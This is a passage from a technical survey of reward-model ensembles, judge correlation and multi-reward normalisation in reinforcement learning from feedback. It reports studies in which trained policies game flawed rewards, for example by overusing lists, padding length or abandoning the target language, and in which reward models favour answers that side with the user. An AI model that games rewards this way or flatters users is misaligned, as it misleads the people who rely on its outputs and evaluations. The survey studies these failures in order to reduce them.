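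The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare the outputs. PaLM 2 also rated the outputs from single reward models significantly worse on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles did significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles on summaries, but not on dialogue.

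The results for reinforcement learning were less reassuring. With the smallest reward models (220 million parameters) on dialogue, halving the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's average score under every arrangement. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models and from 1.50 to 0.04 for fine-tuning ensembles that used the mean. Pretraining ensembles fell least, from 1.75 to 1.22. Subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tuning ensembles' final score slightly, to 0.24, but the pretraining ensembles then scored 0.64, well below their result with the plain mean.

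Eisenstein and colleagues were more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimisation, and their results offer less support for conservative rules. Part of the difference may come from the quality of the reward models. Conservative rules did slightly better when Eisenstein and colleagues used their smallest models to pick summaries, and they suggest that high variance is a bigger problem for models of that size. The reward models of Coste and colleagues were smaller still, and conservative rules had their clearest advantage when the labels were noisy. The amount of optimisation also differed. Picking the best of 12,500 outputs gives a flawed rule far more chances to fail than picking the best of 64.

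### All 31 panels of five judges

Comparing a single reward model with an ensemble can mislead if the single model happens to be unusually good or bad. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, avoided this by testing all 31 possible panels of five automatic judges, from each judge alone to all five together. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and each panel picked one solution.

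They compared the plain mean with the minimum, an uncertainty penalty, the best single judge and two more elaborate rules. The first of the elaborate rules weights judges according to how their errors vary together, and the second, CARE, tries to correct for hidden factors that influence several judges at once. They tuned the rules on one set of problems and tested them on 120 others.

With all five judges and 32 solutions, the plain mean picked a correct solution for 12 of the 120 test problems (10.0 per cent). The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and the error-based weights each did so for 13 (10.8 per cent), CARE for 11 (9.2 per cent) and the best single judge for 9 (7.5 per cent). None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

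Combining judges helped a little. The five-judge panel picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. It also reduced how much the winning solution's score overstated its real quality.

This study gives better evidence about the number of judges than about the rules for combining their scores. The generator solved only 3 per cent of the problems it attempted, and only about 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct solution among the 32, so the rules had few chances to differ. A stronger generator or a different task might reveal a difference. The result agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that no conservative rule beat the mean for larger reward models either.

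There is also a mathematical reason for the rules to perform alike. If the reward models disagree by the same amount about every output, subtracting the standard deviation or the variance lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Taking the minimum has a similar effect, because with five models whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest score averages about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The rules produce different policies only to the extent that the models disagree more about some outputs than others.

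### Weight averaging

An ensemble must run several models for every output it scores. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four reward models, each with 1.1 billion parameters, took 4.04 times as long as one model.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the extra cost by averaging the models themselves instead of their scores. If φ₁ to φ_M are the parameters of M reward models, the merged model has parameters

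φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

Averaging the reward models' parameters produces one reward model of ordinary size. This works when the models start from the same pretrained model, because the shared start limits how far their parameters drift apart. Averaging two unrelated neural networks would usually produce one that performs badly, because they can store the same ability in different places. Ramé and colleagues make the models differ by varying the learning rate, the order of the data and other training settings. Some also start from different points in the preceding stage of training, in which the language model learns from example answers.

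Averaging parameters can favour commonly learned features more strongly than averaging scores does. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. The feature's influence is proportional to p if developers average many models' scores. It is proportional to p² if they average the parameters, because the feature must appear both in the model's internal representation and in the layer that turns this representation into a score. A feature that 90 per cent of runs learn therefore has 4.5 times the influence of one that 20 per cent learn under score averaging, but about 20 times under parameter averaging.

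Merging the reward models' weights should help with wrong labels, because each run memorises them in its own way. Ramé and colleagues tested this by swapping a quarter of the training labels. The merged model fitted the swapped labels less closely than the score average did, and it was slightly more accurate on summaries from new sources.

Averaging reward models' parameters could also suppress minority preferences. Ramé and colleagues suggest merging reward models trained on data from different groups of annotators. If only one group cared about a feature, few of the models would learn it, and averaging parameters would suppress it more strongly than averaging scores. Their experiments do not test this, since all the runs used the same preference data.

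In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with six merged reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single one. The judge was the language model that had also produced the preference labels, so the result measures how well the policy learned that model's preferences. Merging ten models delayed reward hacking but did not raise the best performance, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. To save resources, the researchers tested score averaging with only two models. Merging two models did better than averaging their scores, but the researchers did not compare six merged models with an ensemble of six.

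Weight averaging requires a shared pretrained model, so it also rules out the most useful source of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found. And a merged model gives only one score, so developers can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

Despite these limits, Google DeepMind used weight averaging in training its open Gemma 3 models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, among the rewards for reinforcement learning. The other rewards include the results of running code and correct answers to mathematics problems. Because Google DeepMind changed several parts of the training at once, the models' benchmark results do not show how much weight averaging contributed.

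### Shared backbones and merged experts

Another way to save compute is to let the reward models share most of their parameters. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) report in *Towards Reliable Alignment* that ten separate reward models built on Gemma 2B take up about 90 gigabytes. They reduced the compute needed for training by freezing the underlying language model's layers. Other researchers put several scoring layers on one shared model, or give each ensemble member a small set of extra parameters, a technique called LoRA. In a comparison that Fu and Xue cite, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their scoring layers. This fits the finding that ensembles work better when their members can differ more.

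Fu and Xue combine sharing with merging. They make eight copies, or "experts", of certain layers of a language model. One expert is always active, while a small routing network chooses which of the others to use for each piece of text. After training on preference data, they average the experts into a single reward model, giving the always-active expert a weight of 75 per cent. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, whereas a four-model ensemble takes four times as long. Scoring takes no longer than with one model.

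They then trained policies with their merged model and with four-model ensembles, and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers. The best version of the merged model won 22.0 per cent of comparisons against the mean ensemble and lost 17.6 per cent, with the rest tied. Its lead was larger against ensembles that used the minimum (28.3 to 11.5) or the variance penalty (23.9 to 13.7), so the mean was again the strongest of the three ensemble rules. A version of the merged model that used fewer experts at a time during training lost to the mean ensemble, 11.8 to 17.1.

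The reward models in this comparison were weak. On one test of helpfulness, the ordinary single model agreed with the human choice 44.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, and the best merged model reached 57.6 per cent. Merging can match an ensemble at this level of accuracy, but it may not do so with stronger reward models.

### What pessimism costs

A conservative rule treats low scores as more likely to be right when reward models disagree. Suppose output A in the earlier example is a poem with an unusual structure. Its true quality might be 4, as two models predict, or 1, as the third predicts, while output B's true quality is 2.5. A is the better choice on average if the two high scores have more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Using the mean amounts to setting this chance at two in three, while using the minimum amounts to setting it at zero.

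The probability that a lone low score is correct depends on how the output was found. Among a handful of ordinary samples, the low score may well be a mistake. But when a policy has searched through thousands of outputs for high rewards, many of the highest scores will be errors, so a lone low score deserves more attention. This may be why the conservative rules helped most under heavy optimisation with noisy reward models.

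Banerjee and Gopalan penalise the policy more heavily for favouring outputs on which the reward models disagree. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a policy trained this way is no more likely to underperform the reference model than one that ignores disagreement. They also note that ignoring disagreement can lead to higher reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

In a simulation with 1,000 possible outputs, a cautious policy that tended to avoid uncertain outputs had more consistent results than a policy without this caution. When the reliability of the scores varied widely between outputs, the standard deviation of the results was 0.04 with caution and 0.13 without it, while the average reward was about 4.64 for both. But the simulation did not make the best outputs especially uncertain. If they were, the cautious policy would also avoid some of them.

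Reward models tend to disagree on unfamiliar outputs, which in creative work plausibly include original answers as well as attempts to exploit the reward. The variance is the same in both cases, so a variance penalty cannot remove the exploits while protecting the original answers. Taking the minimum score across a larger ensemble makes this worse, because each added model is another chance for a low score.

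Uncertainty can also raise an output's score. Hahami and colleagues show that the same kind of derivation, with an uncertain reward but no imagined opponent, gives β log( (1/k) Σ exp(rᵢ / β) ), which scores contested outputs above their mean reward. With β = 0.1, output A would get 3.96 and output B 2.89. This version would encourage the policy to explore, but would also reward any output that even one model scores too highly. Developers deciding whether to be pessimistic are therefore choosing which mistakes to risk, and they cannot settle that from the variance alone.

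The experiments on conservative rules reveal little about how many good but unusual outputs these rules reject. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues relied mainly on larger reward models as judges, which may also score such outputs too low. Afrin and Shihab used an answer key, but a school mathematics problem has one correct answer, so their test could not show whether a rule narrows the range of good answers. A better test would have people rate the outputs that the mean accepts and the minimum rejects, on tasks where many different answers can be good.

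## Errors that all the reward models share

Conservative rules don't help when every reward model overrates the same output. Suppose five reward models each add a point to any answer with bullet points. The mean, median and minimum then all rise by a point, and the variance does not change. Agreement between reward models is therefore good evidence of quality only if they tend to make different mistakes.

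### Splitting a score into quality and error

Afrin and Shihab separate the error that reward models have in common from the error that belongs to each one. If we leave out offsets that apply to every output for a prompt, a simple version for reward model j is

score = q + c + uⱼ.

Here q is the output's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and uⱼ is model j's own error. Both kinds of error vary from output to output, average zero and are independent of each other. The mean score of J models is

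q + c + (u₁ + … + u_J) / J.

The models' own errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is Var(u)/J. The shared error c is the same in every score, so averaging leaves it untouched. The variance of the mean's error is therefore

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Let σ² be the error variance of a single model, Var(c) + Var(u), and let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors, which equals Var(c)/σ². The variance of the mean's error then becomes

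σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

If the errors of J reward models have equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The panel is thus only as reliable as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models, a figure known as the effective number of votes. For five models at ρ = 0.5, it is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.67. As J grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a panel of any size is less reliable than two independent models.

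| Number of models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

This calculation assumes that each output has one true quality. If annotators want different things, some of what it counts as a model's own error may accurately reflect one group's preferences, and averaging shrinks that too.

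### What disagreement leaves out

A natural measure of disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Quality and shared error are the same in every score, so they cancel, leaving only the models' own errors. The expected value of this measure is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. Adding the variance of the mean's error gives σ², so for models of a given accuracy, less disagreement means a less accurate mean.

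If five reward models each have error variance σ² = 1 and their errors are independent, their disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of their mean is 0.2. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the error variance of the mean rises to 0.92. The correlated panel looks far more certain, but its average is much less accurate. Disagreement is still not a good sign in itself, because it also rises when the individual models get worse.

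Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be calculated from the scores alone. If we add some amount h to any output's true quality and subtract h from every model's error, the scores stay the same. For example, if five reward models all score a list 2 points above the same answer in prose, the list may really be 2 points better, or all five may overrate lists by 2 points. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information, such as human ratings or an answer key, or an extra assumption about the errors.

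Researchers often estimate each panel member's error by subtracting a stronger model's score, which they treat as the true quality, from the member's score. The stronger model's own noise then enters every estimate and can't be distinguished from error the members share. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this problem, because their noise cancels when researchers compare the two sets of estimates. But such measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two learned evaluators from different model families, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Using more models to measure shared error may therefore not work for conversation or creative writing.

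### How search exploits the remaining error

Shared error does more harm when a policy searches for high scores. Suppose an ensemble picks the best of K outputs by mean score, and v is the variance of the mean's error. The amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality can't exceed the largest error among the K outputs. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the chance that any one error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v), so the chance that at least one of them does is at most K × exp(−t²/2v). This becomes small once t is well above √(2v log K). A more careful version of the argument shows that the expected overstatement, apart from any offset for the whole prompt, is at most

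√(2v log K).

The table shows this ceiling for models with σ² = 1. The larger K is the number of outputs in Coste and colleagues' biggest best-of-n test.

| Panel | K = 16 | K = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.35 | 4.34 |
| Five models, independent errors | 1.05 | 1.94 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.5 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| Unlimited models, ρ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.07 |

When reward models' scores are averaged, the correlation ρ between their errors affects the upper limit on how much the chosen output's score is expected to overstate its quality. At ρ = 0.5, going from five models to an unlimited number lowers this limit by less than a tenth. The expected loss of quality, compared with picking the best output, is at most twice the limit. A worse output wins only if its error exceeds the best output's error by at least the gap in quality, and the factor of two allows for the first error being very high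 while the second is very low.

The bound limits the overstatement but does not predict its size. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 settings with normally distributed errors, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of the bound, while the loss of quality never exceeded 12 per cent of its own bound. They also tried to calculate a related guarantee for real solutions to school mathematics problems, but their 80 pairs of solutions were too few to give a useful limit. They estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs.

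The slow growth with K offers little reassurance about reinforcement learning either. The distribution of the reward models' errors stays fixed during best-of-n sampling, but a policy in training can move towards outputs on which those errors are much larger.

### Hacks that every scorer rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors even in their pretraining ensembles. In the dialogue task's preference data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training on the ensemble's mean score, the policy used lists in roughly 50 per cent of its answers, as did policies trained on three of the individual reward models. The annotators had shown no general preference for lists, which is a good reason to call this increase reward hacking rather than an improvement.

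During training, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in both length and overlap with the original text. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. Ensembles helped little on this task, possibly because every reward model favoured short summaries.

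Their explanation is that disagreement between the models in an ensemble is a useful sign of error near the boundary between good and bad outputs in the training data, but that ensembles are overconfident far from it, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The variance can then be low where a penalty would be most useful.

Judges from different companies can also all push a policy toward longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, with language models as judges scoring its answers against written criteria. Answers averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after it, depending on which of four judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was used. At least some of the extra length had no benefit. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty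 to training with GPT-4o mini, the average fell from 3,869 characters to 1,815, while the score on a medical benchmark rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for shared errors in five openly available reward models. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". All five also tended to side with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise got right, the model favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Three of the five models came from the same training pipeline, so some of this similarity is unsurprising.

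The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. An ensemble of old and new models might therefore cancel some of the length error, but it would keep the bias against admitting uncertainty, which all the models shared.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Several studies have measured the effective number of votes directly, mostly with language models as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made by giving each of seven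 models three prompts, to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver".

| Study and task | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing an explanation | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
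| Kohli, choosing the better answer | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product claims | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

In Kohli's main test, nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent accuracy, 22 points more than the real panel. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Five judges were worth almost two independent votes on average, and adding the other four raised that by about 0.2 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

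Some of these "errors" are disputable, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that divided people, and a judge whose choice matches that of a large minority is not clearly wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

Difficult questions can also make errors coincide without any shared bias. For comparison, Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the people's answers to each question. These panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Because the draws were independent, differences in difficulty between questions were enough to cause this reduction. Difficulty therefore explains part of the judges' count of two, but the gap between the judges and the simulated panels suggests that the judges' errors also have other causes in common.

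Using models from different companies gives mixed results. In Scarinci and colleagues' panel, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges using the same model with different prompts and at 0.34 between judges using different models. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8 per cent accuracy, against 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies (about 0.44 against 0.39). The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the panel's worth to 1.9 votes.

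Asking one judge repeatedly is usually worse still. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from Qwen3 judges on a deliberately tricky benchmark. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. A formula that accounted for the correlation predicted the accuracy of these repeated-vote panels to within 2 percentage points, while one that assumed independence was typically off by 8 or 9 points.

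A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. Scarinci and colleagues' panel beat its best member by 3 points, and an annotator found no mistakes in 100 of its unanimous verdicts. But the comparison favours the panel, because 89 per cent of the reference labels were ones the researchers had accepted when the panel's majority agreed with them. The 100 verdicts also came from that group, and finding no mistakes in 100 verdicts is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent.

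In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), the consensus of eleven judges matched human verdicts on 96.0 per cent of conversations, compared with 92.5 per cent for the best single judge. When all eleven agreed, their verdict matched the human one 99.1 per cent of the time. The judges had to decide whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer, so most cases were probably clear-cut.

Panels can do much worse when their members share a misconception. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges judged cases that another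 kind of automatic judge had confidently got wrong. They repeated its mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent.

### Reducing shared error

Choosing more varied models helps, within limits. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning ensembles is good evidence for this because it changed only the random seeds. However, the list and length hacks survived even in the more varied ensembles. In Scarinci and colleagues' data, an unlimited number of judges with the correlation found between different models would be equivalent to only about 2.9 independent votes. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise the equivalent for nine judges from 2.2 votes to 3.5. How to achieve that reduction is an open question. A model's brand is a poor guide, so developers need to measure the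 correlation on cases with known answers.

The evidence is stronger for giving judges a reference text to check against. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small language models judge factual claims, some of which contained a wrong number. Without a reference, a majority of the judges accepted 43 per cent of the false claims, and the judges unanimously accepted 20 per cent. Rechecking only the claims on which the judges disagreed missed that 20 per cent. Rechecking every claim the majority had accepted against a trusted reference removed all the false ones.

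Those references directly contradicted the false claims, which made the check easy. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search to find evidence for scientific claims, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21 to about 2 per cent, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from about 60 to 30 per cent. References made the judges worse at assessing claims that contradicted themselves: they accepted about 14 per cent of these false claims with a reference and 1 per cent without one.

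New evidence can also expose a false consensus, though most wrong answers survive it. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight answers sampled from a model to a medical question often agreed, but 13 to 22 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79 per cent on a much harder one. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers in one test. Giving it retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14 to 27 per cent of the wrong answers and 3 to 6 per cent of the correct ones.

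Developers can correct a shared error directly once they know about it, as with the length penalty for medical answers. Fein and colleagues removed a pattern of internal activity associated with hedging from each of their five reward models. This reduced every model's bias against uncertain answers, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. The same approach did not work for the models' tendency to side with the user, because it also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

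Open-ended outputs have no answer key, so the remaining option is to collect new human labels on the policy's current outputs. These could show, for instance, whether people want lists in half of all answers. Labelling only the outputs on which the reward models disagree would miss the shared errors. A random sample of highly rewarded outputs would include some that every model overrates. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Their own small trial of training on pairs chosen by disagreement was inconclusive.

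The main argument for collecting fresh labels is the proof that scores alone can't reveal shared error. None of these studies retrained reward models on new labels to see how much of the error would disappear. Annotators can also share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, and new labels from the same kind of annotator would then confirm the reward models' mistake.

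## Combining rewards that measure different qualities

The reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same quality. Developers also train on rewards that measure different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is short, or whether an image is beautiful and whether it matches the prompt. These rewards can conflict even if all of them are accurate. Adding the scores together determines how much of one quality the policy can give up for a gain in another, and developers often set this trade-off without meaning to.

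### Weighted sums and scale

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. A reward's influence depends on both its weight and how much the reward varies between outputs, so the weights alone don't show which rewards matter most.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated this influence for GRPO, which computes each output's advantage from its total reward. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group of outputs is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

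σᵢ / σ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, including its weight, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Suppose two rewards have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. When they used GRPO to maximise the sum of the two rewards, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output in English scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons.

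One remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that each of K uncorrelated rewards has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K. This raised the win rate to 68.8 per cent.

A similar experiment with Chinese suggests that much of this benefit came from limiting the damage done by a flawed reward. After ordinary GRPO, 68.7 per cent of the outputs were not in Chinese and the win rate was 33.2 per cent, compared with 5.6 and 71.7 per cent after separate normalisation. When the researchers changed the readability reward to penalise text in the wrong language, the win rates were much closer, at 71.5 per cent for ordinary GRPO and 74.0 per cent for separate normalisation.

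Giving rewards equal influence is not always the right choice. In a third experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Ordinary GRPO raised a Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising each reward separately left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a developer willing to accept slightly longer answers in return for better ones would prefer the ordinary GRPO result.

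### GDPO step by step

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed the same idea further at the chip company NVIDIA. GDPO stands for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, and it works in four steps:

1. Sample a group of outputs for each prompt and score every output with every reward.
2. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
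3. Multiply the results by the chosen weights and add them up for each output.
4. Subtract the mean of these sums across the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation, so that advantages do not grow as developers add rewards.

The final step is the main addition to the method of Ichihara and colleagues. Without it, training sometimes failed.

Liu, Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference from GRPO with two outputs and two rewards. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so an output's total can be 0, 1 or 2.

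| Totals of the two outputs | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the final step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GRPO divides by the spread of the total rewards, so an output that beats its rival on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that beats it on only one. GDPO calculates each reward's contribution separately. For the better output, a reward contributes 0.71 if it separates the two outputs and nothing if it is the same for both. The contributions add up to 1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2, because both rewards separate the outputs, and to 0.71 when the totals are 0 and 1, because only one does.

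Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would also distinguish these cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But GDPO preserves many more distinctions when there are more outputs or rewards.

GDPO does not resolve direct conflicts between rewards. If one of two outputs earns only the first reward and the other only the second, the contributions cancel and both advantages are zero. The same happens with three outputs if the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1, because the normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when weighted equally. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that GDPO avoids cancellation with three outputs, including in this example.

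Separate normalisation also changes the relative weight of the rewards from one prompt to the next. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a question. Eight are correct, and one of those eight is the only answer over the length limit. A plain sum gives this answer the same total as a short wrong one. Under GDPO, it gets −3.75 for length, because that failure is rare, and only 0.97 for correctness, for a sum of −2.78. A short wrong answer gets −0.72. The policy therefore learns to avoid the long correct answer more strongly than the wrong ones. On a question with one correct answer in 16, the same arithmetic gives more weight to correctness.

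### How much GDPO improves results

Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for the required format. Over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. When GRPO was used without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

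They then trained three models on mathematics problems, with a reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
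| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but accuracy was still lower than before training. The competition has only 30 questions, so the accuracy gaps for the two larger models each amount to less than one question. On easier mathematics benchmarks, GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. In a programming experiment with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's answers were shorter and had fewer bugs.

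Other groups have had mixed results. Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026, *BalCapRL*) trained a model to describe images, using separate rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. Training with GRPO on the summed rewards made the model worse on all three caption benchmarks, while normalising each reward separately made it better on all three. For example, a score for correct and complete descriptions was 43.3 before training, 38.0 after GRPO on the sum and 52.0 after separate normalisation.

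*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use and found a less consistent benefit. With rewards for correctness and length, GDPO was less accurate than GRPO for two of three models. When a format reward was added, GDPO was more accurate for all three, though by only 0.1 points for one of them.

### What normalisation leaves open

Normalising puts rewards on a common scale but doesn't show which should have more influence. If they are then weighted equally, a reward that is mostly noise has as much influence as an accurate one. Ichihara and colleagues note that equal weights are a poor choice when one quality matters more than another, such as safety over style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

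*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning safe movements, warns that dividing rewards by their spread can distort training when the original scales encode priorities. If a developer makes the collision penalty a hundred times larger than the penalty for a jerky ride, normalising them separately removes that difference unless the developer restores it with weights.

Another problem with normalising each reward separately is that it magnifies trivial differences in rewards that barely vary, as GRPO does with a single reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO's normalisation, the lower bound on the noise in the training signal is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

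Correlated rewards also distort the balance. Suppose a developer uses two nearly identical scores for beauty and one score, unrelated to beauty, for faithfulness to the prompt. Beauty then counts double. Ichihara and colleagues' formula for correlated rewards gives each beauty score a correlation of about 0.89 with the advantage, and faithfulness a correlation of 0.45. *CorrGRPO* (2026) offers a correction for correlations that can be added to GDPO's final step, but there it doesn't change the balance between beauty and faithfulness, because it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number.

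### Dropping outputs on which rewards conflict

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO is still a form of weighting, in which conflicting preferences interfere with each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues try to reduce the interference by leaving conflicted outputs out of training. Their strict rule drops any output with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another, in effect requiring a unanimous vote. A softer rule keeps an output if

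|sum of its advantages| / sum of their absolute values

exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. An output with advantages of 2.0 and −0.2 has a ratio of 0.82, so the softer rule keeps it and the strict rule drops it. One with 1.2 and −0.8 has a ratio of 0.2, and both rules drop it. The method also gives less weight to prompts for which few outputs remain.

On tool use with two rewards, the strict rule improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the better of GRPO and GDPO. These gains are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were roughly 1 to 6 points. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose from 5.76 to 5.81 for one model and from 5.60 to 5.70 for another. The scores came from the same reward models used in training, so they do not show that people would notice an improvement.

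Dropping conflicted outputs makes sense if the conflict is mostly noise, but Liu, Liu and colleagues found that while conflicts over tool use often faded during training, those between helpfulness and harmlessness persisted. For example, a detailed answer to a medical question might be more helpful than the others but slightly less safe. If that answer is dropped, the policy can't learn from it how much risk the extra help is worth.

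### When a condition works better than a weight

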